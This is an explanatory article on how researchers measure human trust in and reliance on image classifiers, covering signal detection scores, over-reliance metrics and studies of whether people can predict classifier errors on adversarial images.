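# Measuring human trust in image classifiers by behaviour, and whether trust matches accuracy

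## Image classifiers, trust and reliance

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one of a set of categories, for example by labelling the plant in a photograph as a magnolia or identifying a tumour in a scan. Phone apps use classifiers to name plants, and London's Metropolitan Police has considered using them to sort digital evidence, partly to spare officers from viewing graphic material (Ingram, Moreton and colleagues, 2021, *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*). Classifiers make mistakes, so users have to decide whether to accept each label, usually without knowing how the program arrived at it. Psychologists and computer scientists study this decision as a question of trust. They mainly want to know whether people trust a classifier about as much as its accuracy warrants.

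### From pixels to a label

Most of the classifiers in this research are neural networks, programs whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A digital picture is a grid of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels high and 224 wide, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue brightness value for every pixel, or 150,528 values. The network's first layer takes a small patch of this grid, multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch contains the pattern that the weights match, such as an edge running from dark to light. The layer repeats this at every position in the picture with dozens of different sets of weights, producing dozens of maps, each showing where one pattern occurs. The next layer does the same to those maps. After several layers the numbers depend on large regions of the picture and on combinations of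 patterns, and a last layer combines them into one score per category.

A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. If the scores are 4 for cat, 2 for fox and 1 for dog, the powers are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The category with the highest probability becomes the label, and its probability is usually used as the confidence score, the system's estimate of how likely the label is to be correct.

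Engineers set the weights by training the network. They start with random weights, run labelled pictures through the network, and repeatedly shift every weight a little in the direction that would have raised the probability of the correct label. This procedure doesn't guarantee that labels with a score of 0.84 are right 84% of the time, and a network can give a high score to a picture quite unlike its training data. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) used such a case in a study of skin-lesion images, *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI). Their classifier gave the picture a score of 98 out of 100 for melanoma, a skin cancer, while a separate measure of the picture's familiarity, based on the training images, was 11.

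Engineers measure a classifier's accuracy on a test set, a group of labelled pictures not used in training. Accuracy is the share of these pictures on which the network's label matches the recorded one. Because this figure is an average, a classifier with 90 percent accuracy may be nearly perfect on fire engines and poor on breeds of terrier. Accuracy also depends on the recorded labels, which can be incomplete or wrong. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, had annotators relabel 31,250 test pictures from ImageNet, the standard collection, which has 1,000 categories. About 38 percent of the pictures showed things from more than one category, and about 4 percent showed nothing from any of them. One picture officially labelled "sunglasses" also contains a T-shirt and a bubble. Whether a person is right to expect a classifier to fail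 on that picture can therefore depend on which set of labels is used.

Researchers call such a network opaque, or a black box, because its users see the output but not how the network reached it. This is partly due to secrecy, but even an engineer who can read every weight can still be unable to explain why the network labelled one photograph "pier" and the next "viaduct". Each label depends on millions of multiplications, and no single one explains it.

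### From AlexNet to vision-language models

The trust studies repeatedly use AlexNet (2012), VGG-16 (2014) and ResNet-50 (2015), which have eight, sixteen and fifty layers of weights respectively. Each is more accurate than the one before, and the standard version of each assigns an image to one of ImageNet's 1,000 fixed categories. In 2025 and 2026, members of the public who want help with a puzzling photograph are more likely to use a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together. Chatbots of this kind answer in free text, so scoring them against a list of categories requires matching their wording to the list. Sometimes the answer is not on the list, even when the prompt includes the full list.

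General ability has not automatically made these models the best labellers. Kisel and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 76.4 percent on their ImageNet pictures, against 90.1 percent for the best specialised classifier. With corrected labels, the scores were 82.4 and 90.0 percent, so label errors explained a good part of GPT-4o's apparent weakness. Models have improved a great deal since. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports 92.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra on 24 visual tasks such as matching shapes, counting points and completing jigsaws, and 80.6 percent on a version that departs from the main set. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3 and 48.7 percent on the same two sets. These tasks do not test object labelling, so progress on them does not establish how well the same models name what a photograph shows.

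A model that does well on general labels can still do poorly on specialist ones. *BananaVLM* (2026) tested five of Google's Gemini models from generations before Gemini 4 on pictures of banana plants. All five scored 90 percent or more on a basic identification task, but the best score for classifying the disease was 42 percent. A smaller model that the researchers tuned on about 800 labelled images scored almost 50 percentage points higher on disease classification.

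The move from classifiers like AlexNet to multimodal models affects the study of trust in at least two ways. First, a person who has seen a model name plants correctly has learned little about how well it will identify plant diseases. Second, a model's answer to a given picture is less fixed. AlexNet returns the same label for the same input every time, but Kisel and colleagues found that the number and order of pictures in a request substantially affect a multimodal model's accuracy. The experimental tasks can be used with the newer systems without much trouble, but the numerical results of the older studies may not apply to them.

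### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Research on trust in machines is older than these networks and developed through work on autopilots, factory controllers and alarms. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of calibrating trust in decision aids to a model that Muir published in 1987. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), crediting Muir, describes the ideal as a user whose trust corresponds exactly to what the system can do.

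Most later work borrows its definition of trust from Lee and See (2004). In *Trust in automation*, they treat trust as an attitude in which a person expects an agent, human or machine, to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by being wrong. Trust is therefore a state of the person, and differs from trustworthiness, which a classifier has to the extent that it does the task well. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, stress that trust can easily fail to match trustworthiness, because people infer trustworthiness from limited cues, and a sound system can look unreliable or a poor one impressive.

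Everett and colleagues also report a philosophical objection that only beings with motives can be trusted in the full sense, and that people merely rely on a machine, as they rely on a chair. The objection may be correct, but it matters little here, because in studies of classifiers trust has a narrower meaning, the expectation of good performance, which people can have of a machine.

A person relies on a classifier by acting on its output or by leaving the task to it. Accepting a label the system offers is compliance, which Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, describe as the active counterpart of letting a system run without interfering. Lee and See give examples of both over-reliance and under-reliance. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty over-relied on an automated navigation system. They did not step in when it malfunctioned, and the ship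 drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills under-relied on automated controllers, rejecting them and losing their potential benefits.

Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the system shape trust, which is an attitude. Trust then shapes an intention, which people act on if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also affects reliance. Kohn and colleagues describe a proposal by Lee and Moray that people hand a task over when their trust in the machine exceeds their confidence in themselves. This matters more for pictures than for most automation because people recognise everyday objects at a glance, so someone can think highly of a classifier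 and still overrule it on a clear photograph of a dog.

Lee and See name three kinds of information on which people base their trust: performance (how well the system has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). An opaque classifier hides most of the process, so its user must judge it largely by its correct and incorrect answers. *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray's early experiment on a simulated industrial plant, found that operators' trust ratings rested mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. That result needs some caution, because FORRT's entry on the paper, in an atlas of repeated studies, lists a 2021 replication as failed.

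People who see the same hits and misses can trust a system to different degrees. Hoff and Bashir's review, *Trust in automation* (2015), drew on 127 experiments and divided the sources of this variation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, shaped by age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as mood, workload and the difficulty of the task. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system, with an initial part based on reputation and experience with similar systems, and a dynamic part that changes during use. Ingram and colleagues included all three in their classifier study. They gave people a questionnaire on their general tendency to trust machines, blurred and cropped half of the pictures to make the task harder, and showed each person a series of correct and incorrect labels.

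### Two kinds of calibration

Suppose two neighbours, Ana and Ben, use the same phone app to name garden plants. Over a summer, each takes the same 100 photographs, and the app names the plant correctly in 80 of them. The 20 it gets wrong are all sharp, well-lit pictures of grasses. Ana has noticed that the app fails on grasses. Ben believes it fails on blurry pictures, but the 20 blurry pictures are all of roses, which the app names correctly.

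| | Trusts the app, app is right | Trusts the app, app is wrong | Doubts the app, app is right | Doubts the app, app is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Ben | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Ana and Ben both trust the app on 80 pictures out of 100, and the app is right on 80. Both therefore have average calibration, which means that a person's overall level of trust matches the classifier's overall accuracy. Only Ana has case-by-case calibration, which means trusting the classifier on the images it gets right and not on those it gets wrong. If they each use a good field guide to check the 20 plants they don't trust the app on, Ana ends the summer with no wrong names. Ben ends it with 20, because the plants he looked up were roses that the app had already named correctly.

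Perfect case-by-case calibration guarantees average calibration, because a person who trusts exactly the correct labels trusts as many labels as are correct. When case-by-case calibration is imperfect, average calibration can be poor even if the user never accepts a wrong label. For example, a very cautious user who trusts the app on 40 pictures, all labelled correctly, may still trust it far too little overall.

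Lee and See drew related distinctions for automation in general. Their "calibration" is the match between trust and capability, which fails when people overtrust or distrust a system. Their "temporal specificity" is the degree to which trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability, and is the closest of their terms to the case-by-case idea. Their "functional specificity" is trust that differs between the functions of one system. Users need this when a model can identify a banana plant but misjudges its disease.

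Trust that matches accuracy case by case is probably harder to acquire than trust that matches overall accuracy. People can learn that an app is right four times in five by counting its hits and misses. To know which answers to doubt, they also need some cue, in the picture or from the system, that tends to accompany errors.

### Why researchers watch what people do

Most studies measure trust by asking people about it. Kohn and colleagues found 16 types of self-report measure and nine behavioural ones. The most common of all these types was a scale the researchers had created for their own study, often a single question. Questionnaires are inexpensive and target the attitude directly, but they either interrupt the task or come after it and depend on memory. Respondents may also understand the terms differently from the researchers. The 418 people in the study by Ventura and colleagues had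 difficulty distinguishing between trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy.

One overall rating of a classifier can be compared only with its overall accuracy, so Ana and Ben, who would give the same answer, would look equally well calibrated. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a response to every picture. Researchers can collect a rating for each picture, as Ventura and colleagues did, but the choices people make during the task already provide the same detail.

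Another reason to measure behaviour is that it affects outcomes. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, give the example of a radiographer who reads scans with a machine's help, where the diagnosis matters far more than the radiographer's opinion of the machine. They cite several studies in which people's stated trust did not match their actual use. But *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that people with quite different levels of trust can make the same decision to rely on a system. This is a reason to collect evidence of both stated trust and behaviour.

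Experiments on trust in image classifiers observe people's behaviour in three kinds of task. In a prediction task, a person looks at a picture and predicts either the classifier's label or whether it will be correct, before seeing the output. In an advice task, the person sees the classifier's label and accepts or overrules it. In a supervision task, the classifier runs on its own and the person decides whether and when to step in.

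## How guesses and choices are turned into a trust score

In a prediction task, a researcher records whether the person expected the classifier to succeed on each picture and whether it did. This sorts the answers into four groups, and most trust scores are ratios between the sizes of those groups. The choice of ratio matters because the same answers can look like good judgement on one score and no judgement at all on another.

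### Justified positive and negative trust

Call C the set of pictures that the classifier labels correctly, and W the set that it labels wrongly. Akula, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *X-ToM*, a study built around a collaborative game, score people on each set separately:

JPT (justified positive trust) = pictures in C on which the person expected success ÷ all pictures in C

JNT (justified negative trust) = pictures in W on which the person expected failure ÷ all pictures in W

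"Justified" here means only that the expectation came true. A person who expected success for a bad reason and happened to be right gets the same credit as one who understood the classifier. Of the two plant app users, Ana, who knew that the app failed on grasses, has a JPT and a JNT of 100 percent. Ben, who wrongly blamed blurry pictures, has a JPT of 75 percent and a JNT of zero.

Suppose three people each see 100 pictures, of which the classifier labels 80 correctly. Person A expects it to be right every time. Person B has learned that it is right 80% of the time but can't tell when, so expects it to be right on 80 pictures chosen at random. Person C expects it to be right on 72 of the 80 pictures it labels correctly and on 6 of the 20 it gets wrong.

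| | Expected success, classifier right | Expected success, classifier wrong | JPT | JNT | Right guesses out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Person B | about 64 of 80 | about 16 of 20 | about 80% | about 20% | about 68 |
| Person C | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 90% | 70% | 86 |

Person B has perfect average calibration, with 80 expected successes and 80 real ones. Person C, with 78 expected successes, is very slightly off.

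### Why the share of right guesses misleads

The last column is a poor summary of a person's performance, although it is the obvious one to use. Person A never predicted a failure but scores only 6 points below Person C. Person B has the lowest score, even though their overall level of trust is exactly right.

The reason is that the share of right guesses is a weighted average:

share of right guesses = accuracy × JPT + (1 − accuracy) × JNT

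When a classifier is right 80 percent of the time, JPT counts four times as much as JNT, and these weights change with the classifier's accuracy. If accuracy rises to 95 percent while each person's JPT and JNT stay the same, Person A gets 95 of 100 guesses right and Person C gets 89. If accuracy falls to 50 percent, Person A gets 50 right and Person C gets 80. Person A, who trusts the classifier blindly, scores higher than Person C whenever accuracy is above 87.5 percent, even though neither person's ability to judge the classifier has changed.

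This problem appears in *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), in which 88 people predicted whether a program would correctly answer questions about photographs. They were right 59.88 percent of the time, whereas someone who always guessed "success" would have been right 61.52 percent of the time. With successes and failures weighted equally, people scored 54.24 percent, against 50 percent for always guessing "success", so they did have a little insight. They also expected success too often, on 75.46 percent of the questions. Together these figures imply a JPT of about 79 percent and a JNT of about 30 percent, which means that people foresaw fewer than a third of the program's failures.

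Equal weighting means averaging JPT and JNT. Persons A and B then both score 50 percent and Person C scores 80. This is a clear improvement, because anyone who ignores the pictures gets 50 percent on average, however trusting they are and however accurate the classifier is. But the average can still change when only a person's overall level of trust changes. If Person C became more trusting across the board, but no better or worse at telling good cases from bad, JPT might rise to 96 percent while JNT fell to 50. The average would drop from 80 to 73, and a reader might wrongly conclude that Person C now understood the classifier less well.

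### Separating discrimination from a leaning towards trust

Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, handles this by splitting performance into two numbers. It assumes that each picture gives the person an impression, weak or strong, that the classifier will succeed. If the person has any insight into the classifier, the impressions are stronger on average for pictures in C than for pictures in W. The strengths form two overlapping bell curves, one for each set, which the simplest version of the theory assumes are equally wide. The person picks a cutoff strength and expects the classifier to succeed whenever the impression is stronger than that.

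The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime". It measures discrimination. The position of the cutoff, written c, measures the general leaning towards trust or doubt. To calculate both, a researcher needs the hit rate H, which is the same as JPT, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of W on which the person expected success, which is 1 − JNT:

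d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.3) is −0.52. Person C has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3, which gives a d' of 1.28 + 0.52, or about 1.8. Person B's two rates are both 0.8, so d' is zero.

If Person C becomes much stricter and expects success on only 56 of the 80 pictures in C and 2 of the 20 in W, the rates become 0.7 and 0.1, and d' is still 1.8. But the number of right guesses falls from 86 to 74, below the 80 that Person A gets by trusting everything. Average calibration also gets worse, since Person C now expects 58 successes where there are 80. Case-by-case calibration therefore needs a high d', while average calibration depends largely on where the person puts the cutoff.

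A negative c indicates a leaning towards trust, and Person C's original value was −0.38. Some leaning towards trust is reasonable when a classifier is right four times in five, because it is then more likely than not to be right in a doubtful case. A person with Person C's sensitivity would get the most guesses right, about 87, with a c of roughly −0.77.

Person A's hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 1, and because z(1) is infinite, d' is undefined. A common repair is to add 0.5 to the hits and to the false alarms, and 1 to the number of pictures in each set. This gives Person A a d' of about 0.5, which looks respectable even though Person A never discriminated at all. Because C is four times as large as W, the same additions lower the false-alarm rate more than the hit rate. Making the additions proportional to the size of each set gives Person A a d' of zero. Any study of an accurate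 classifier that reports small positive values of d' should therefore state which correction it used.

### Scores for accepting and overruling labels

The simplest score for an advice task is the agreement rate, the share of the person's final answers that match the classifier's labels. But a person and a classifier will agree about images of dogs if both can recognise dogs. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, agreement does not distinguish a person who relied on the system from one who would have given the same answer anyway.

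For this reason, many researchers ask participants for one answer before showing the label and another afterwards. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately, and 20 of them used this sequential procedure. Recording the first answer lets researchers calculate the switch rate, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the number of times a person switched to the system's answer, divided by the number of times the two disagreed at first.

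Take a fourth person, D, and the same classifier, right on 80 pictures of 100:

| First answer and classifier's label | Pictures | Person D adopts the classifier's label |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | already the same |
| Person D wrong, classifier right | 10 | 6 times |
| Person D right, classifier wrong | 15 | 3 times |
| Both wrong, with the same label | 5 | already the same |

Person D ends up agreeing with the classifier on 84 pictures but would have agreed on 75 without seeing any labels, so the total overstates how much Person D relied on the classifier. The switch rate, 9 out of 25 or 36 percent, is a better guide, though it doesn't show whether the switches were wise.

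Researchers need to measure over-reliance and under-reliance, which Raees and Papangelis describe as accepting incorrect advice and rejecting correct advice. These definitions don't specify which labels to divide by. If we count all the labels, Person D's final answers match 8 of the classifier's 20 wrong labels (40 percent) and reject 4 of its 80 correct ones (5 percent), so by this measure Person D relies on it too much. If we count only the labels Person D initially disagreed with, Person D switched to 3 of 15 wrong labels (20 percent) and rejected 4 of 10 correct ones (40 percent), and so seems to rely on it too little.

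The second pair of figures better measures the classifier's influence because it leaves out the 5 pictures on which Person D made the same mistake unprompted. *Knowing About Knowing* and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) both use this approach, but count good decisions rather than mistakes. Their "relative AI reliance" is the share of possible helpful switches that the person made, 6 out of 10 here, and their "relative self-reliance" is the share of possible harmful switches that the person avoided, 12 out of 15. The first calculation is also common. Mehrotra and colleagues found that only about 26 percent of studies of appropriate trust used behavioural measures, and those that did usually added the rate of agreement with correct outputs to the rate of disagreement with incorrect ones. Two published over-reliance figures may therefore have different denominators, in which case they are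 not directly comparable.

Signal detection also works for advice. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, propose using it to test how well job candidates check an AI assistant's work. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied it to ten existing data sets, with more than 41,000 judgements on skin lesions, deepfake videos, news headlines and other material. They counted following correct advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm, and included only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. People adopted the AI's answer 34 percent of the time when it was correct, and kept their own answer 80 percent of the time when the AI was wrong. These averages give a d' of only about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling correct advice from incorrect advice and strongly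 favoured their own first answer.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition of over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, because it depends on hindsight. A person who accepts a label that is very likely to be right has decided well, even if it turns out to be wrong. The definition also leads to contradictions. When a person with an AI adviser does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the natural conclusion is that the person relied on the AI too little. Yet in some experiments with this result, most of the lost performance came from accepting wrong advice, which the definition counts as over-reliance.

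Their alternative compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and chooses between the same two answers. Over-reliance then means siding with the AI in a larger share of disagreements than the ideal decision-maker would. Suppose the pictures contain enough clues for the ideal decision-maker to resolve all 25 of Person D's disagreements correctly, for a total of 95 correct answers. A decision-maker who switched only 9 times, as Person D did, but always on the right pictures, would get 94. Person D gets 88, and so lost 1 correct answer by switching too rarely and 6 by switching on the wrong pictures. Guo and colleagues call these the reliance loss and the discrimination loss. The split is useful in practice because it shows that urging Person D to trust the classifier more could recover very little. Its weakness is that researchers have to estimate how well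 the ideal decision-maker would perform, and even an ideal decision-maker would make mistakes on hard pictures.

Agreement, switching and the usual over-reliance and under-reliance rates give every mistake the same weight. The two losses that Guo and colleagues define can weight mistakes differently, because they are calculated from the score the task assigns to each answer. For Person D, that score was one point per correct answer. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) also measures poor calibration as lost reward, the difference between what the best possible decisions would have earned and what the actual decisions earned. With either method, a researcher can give a missed melanoma more weight than a misnamed flower.

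Some tasks also allow partial reliance. In *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022) had people predict school pupils' grades, showed them an AI's prediction and measured how far they changed their own. If a person estimates that a photograph contains 40 birds, sees a program's estimate of 60 and settles on 45, the person has moved a quarter of the way to the program's estimate. Labels such as "fox" and "dog" have no intermediate answers, so this measure suits classifiers only when people state a probability, such as the chance that a mole is malignant.

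A person may have to decide, before seeing any label, whether to leave a picture to the classifier. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) used a version of this task, which it calls blind delegation, in a study of income prediction. The score was the share of all cases that people handed over. Blind delegation resembles a prediction task with consequences, and researchers can score it in the same way, with JPT, JNT and d'.

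### When the person's own view of the picture stands in for trust

People can often predict whether a classifier will succeed without knowing anything about it. Someone who struggles to make out a blurred photograph may guess that the classifier will get it wrong. If the classifier does tend to fail on blurred photographs, this person's d' will be well above zero, and the score will mainly reflect how much the images people find hard overlap with those the classifier gets wrong.

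One safeguard is to compare people who have watched the classifier at work with people who have not. Both groups see the pictures equally well, so if the first group predicts better, it has probably learned something about the classifier. Another safeguard is to include pictures that people find easy but the classifier gets wrong. It is also essential to hide the classifier's answer during a prediction task. Chandrasekaran and colleagues hid it because anyone who saw the answer could check it against the photograph.

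In advice tasks, asking people for their own answer first helps to separate their view from the classifier's influence. But it may also change their behaviour, since people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to back down. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) used a design that may reduce this effect. Participants judged whether 15 tweets were offensive, then judged 15 "very similar" tweets with a classifier's verdicts attached. The second set was in fact identical to the first. However, people do not always give the same answer twice, so some answers would have changed without the classifier.

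*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes a way to measure trust in a classifier separately from how well the person reads the images unaided. A radiographer needs a certain amount of visual evidence before reporting a tumour. If she trusts the classifier, she needs less evidence after it has flagged a tumour and more after it has reported none. The difference between these two amounts indicates how much weight she gives to the classifier. The method needs many scans with a known diagnosis, including enough that the classifier gets wrong.

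### Predicting a label is harder than predicting success

Some experiments ask people to predict the classifier's exact label, which is harder than predicting only whether the classifier will be right. For example, a person shown a photograph of a husky may expect the classifier to mislabel it "wolf". If the classifier answers "malamute", the person has predicted the failure but not the label. A score of 50 percent on labels can therefore reflect more knowledge of a classifier than 60 percent on success and failure.

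Each task needs its own chance level, and there are several ways to set one for predicting labels. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested people on a program that answered questions about pictures from a list of 1,000 possible answers. Without any training, people predicted its exact answer 21.27 percent of the time. Guessing at random from the list would succeed 0.1 percent of the time, always giving the program's most common answer, "no", 13.4 percent, and giving its most common answer to each particular question 31.43 percent. People beat the first two baselines but not the third, which requires knowledge of the program's habits that newcomers could not have had. On the simpler question of whether the program would be right, untrained people scored 62.66 percent, against 58.29 percent for always guessing that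 it would be right.

A person who ignores the classifier and simply names the object in each picture will match an 80-percent-accurate classifier about 80 percent of the time, if they recognise the objects and know the category names. The baseline for a test of how well people predict the classifier's labels should therefore be close to the classifier's accuracy. *CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives 6.6 percent for random guessing on its label test, which is much too low a baseline for showing that someone understands the classifier. Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring the pictures in W separately, because the classifier's label differs from the true one only in those pictures.

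### Too few errors to test on

A very accurate classifier is hard to study because it rarely fails. At 98 percent accuracy, a random set of 50 pictures contains one error on average, and about 36 percent of such sets contain none, so JNT cannot be calculated for them. With exactly one error, JNT can only be 0 or 100 percent. Under the usual correction, the guess on that one picture shifts d' by about 1.3, which is most of the difference between Person B's d' and Person C's. Even with 20 errors, Person C's JNT of 70 percent has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, compared with 3 for the JPT of 90 percent.

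Advice studies can also have too few informative trials. Papenmeier and colleagues used one classifier that was 97 percent accurate, so each participant had only one chance in 15 tweets to adopt a wrong answer from it. They divided each person's changes of mind by the number of opportunities, which makes scores comparable, but a score based on one opportunity is still uninformative. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), a study of bird identification, had to plan for people whose first answers always matched the AI's. For them, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are both zero divided by zero, so the study set both to 50 percent. This is a reasonable convention, but it gives people who never had an occasion to rely on the AI the same scores as people who relied on it badly half the time.

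The usual remedy is to show more difficult cases than a random sample would contain. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* showed each participant eight cases from each of five bands of model confidence, from barely above 50 percent to nearly 100. The full model was 84 percent accurate on ordinary test data, but the models were 75 percent accurate on the cases in the experiment. This provides more errors to score, but people see a worse system than the one they would meet in use, so their overall trust in the experiment may be a poor guide to their trust outside it. JPT, JNT and d' are safer because their formulas do not depend on the mix of right and wrong labels, although people who notice frequent errors may well become more cautious.

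The alternative is to keep the natural error rate and pool many participants. If 200 people each judge 50 random pictures from a classifier with 98 percent accuracy, about 200 of their 10,000 guesses will be about pictures the classifier got wrong. That is enough to estimate the group's JNT, but not to tell a Person B from a Person C.

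## Whether untrained people can predict a classifier's mistakes

Researchers can get around the shortage of errors by collecting pictures that fool classifiers and asking people about those. Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *When will AI misclassify?*, did this with "natural adversarial examples", which are unedited photographs that many different classifiers get wrong. For example, a classifier might label a bird casting a shadow as a sundial, or a straw beach umbrella as a broom. The participants had no experience of the classifiers, so they could rely only on the photographs and their existing beliefs about machines.

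In the first of five experiments, people accurately judged which photographs machines would get right or wrong. They may simply have picked out the odd-looking photographs, without any idea of what a machine would make of them. In the next three experiments, the researchers therefore asked how a machine would mislabel a photograph. People anticipated the wrong labels too, and they couldn't have known that a machine would label a beach umbrella "broom" just from noticing that the umbrella looked unusual.

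In all four of these experiments, people chose between two alternatives. In the fifth, they saw photographs one at a time in a continuous stream and could still anticipate the errors. This task is closer to supervising a classifier. It is also harder, because people must decide how strange a photograph has to look before they expect a failure, rather than only deciding which of two photographs is the likelier failure.

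Judging whether a classifier got a single photograph right is harder than picking the misclassified photograph out of a pair. In signal detection theory, d' measures how well a person can tell failures from successes. Someone with a d' of 1 would pick correctly from 76 percent of pairs but judge only 69 percent of single photographs correctly, even with the best possible cutoff and equal numbers of successes and failures.

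Equal numbers of correct and incorrect labels are a problem, because a good classifier may fail on only one photograph in twenty. If the same person, using the same cutoff, looked through 1,000 photographs that a classifier labels with 95 percent accuracy, they would expect failure on about 35 of the 50 it gets wrong, but also on about 293 of the 950 it gets right. Only about one in nine of their predictions of failure would be correct.

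The photographs are also extreme cases. ImageNet-A, a well-known collection of natural adversarial examples, contains 7,500 pictures. Gizmodo reported in 2019 that they came from millions of animal photographs on a single website, as well as from pictures of objects. People can see the shadow that makes a classifier label a bird a sundial. Ordinary errors, such as mistaking one breed of terrier for another, may offer no such clue, so people may be worse at predicting them.

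### Guessing the labels of nonsense images

In an earlier study, *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, two of the same researchers (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) used images that others had generated to fool neural networks. Some were abstract patterns or coloured static that a network classified as a familiar object. Others were recognisable pictures altered in ways that changed the network's answer. About 1,800 people took part online in eight experiments. In seven of them, the instructions described a machine that looks at pictures and sometimes "gives surprising answers", and people had to guess which answer it had given.

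The first experiment used 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet had labelled "bagel", "pinwheel" and so on. People chose between AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from the other 47 patterns, and they picked AlexNet's 74 percent of the time. The later experiments offered harder choices or different images, and in each, at least 81 percent of participants beat chance.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to this last statistic. A person choosing among 48 labels beats chance by matching the network on just 2 patterns, and so counts the same as a person who matches it on all 48. They calculated that by this method 45 percent of a blindfolded group would seem to agree with the network. They then went back to the data and worked out how often people chose the network's label on average:

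| Images and choice | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static, eight images | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
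| Photographs with a noisy corner, two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with a misleading texture, two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants matched AlexNet on half or more of the patterns. Agreement varied widely between patterns: many people agreed with AlexNet about one that looks like a chain-link fence, but on 21 of the 48 patterns agreement was no better than chance.

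The "What is this?" experiment matters most for the study of trust. Its participants said what each pattern looked like, without trying to think like a machine, and their answers matched AlexNet's as often as those of people who did try. So people probably didn't need a theory of how the machine worked to give the same answer as AlexNet some of the time.

How well people can guess a network's label depends heavily on the other labels offered. Dujmović and colleagues showed 200 people ten patterns, each with four labels to choose from. One was the label the network had given, such as "volcano" for a pattern containing a fluorescent orange curve. When the other three labels were random, people chose the network's label 50 percent of the time. For a second group, the researchers picked labels that shared some visible feature with the pattern, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for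 the orange curve. This group chose the network's label 28.5 percent of the time, where guessing would give 25 percent. In another experiment, with static images that the researchers had generated themselves, people did no better than chance.

Random alternative labels make the task easy and hand-picked lookalikes make it hard, so neither set is neutral. But a network with 1,000 categories has to choose its label over all the lookalikes, so the harder version is probably closer to predicting a classifier's actual output. Reviewers of *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* noted that people still beat chance in the reanalysed data, and asked whether this supports Zhou and Firestone's more modest conclusion that intuition is a better guide to machine errors than researchers had imagined. It seems to, though intuition is still a weak guide to those errors.

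Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could decipher images with tiny changes to every pixel, such as a famous picture of a panda that a network labels "gibbon". Google DeepMind (2024) later found that subtle changes do have some influence on people. When volunteers had to pick the more cat-like of two altered images, they chose the one altered towards "cat" more than half the time, although they could still see what each picture showed.

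The participants in these guessing games also knew that the machine had given a surprising answer, which users normally don't know. A commentary on the 2019 paper, *Adversarial Analysis of Zhou Firestone render* (2019), points out that people who know this will look for what might have caused the mistake rather than for what the picture shows. Looking for the cause of a known mistake is much easier than predicting one.

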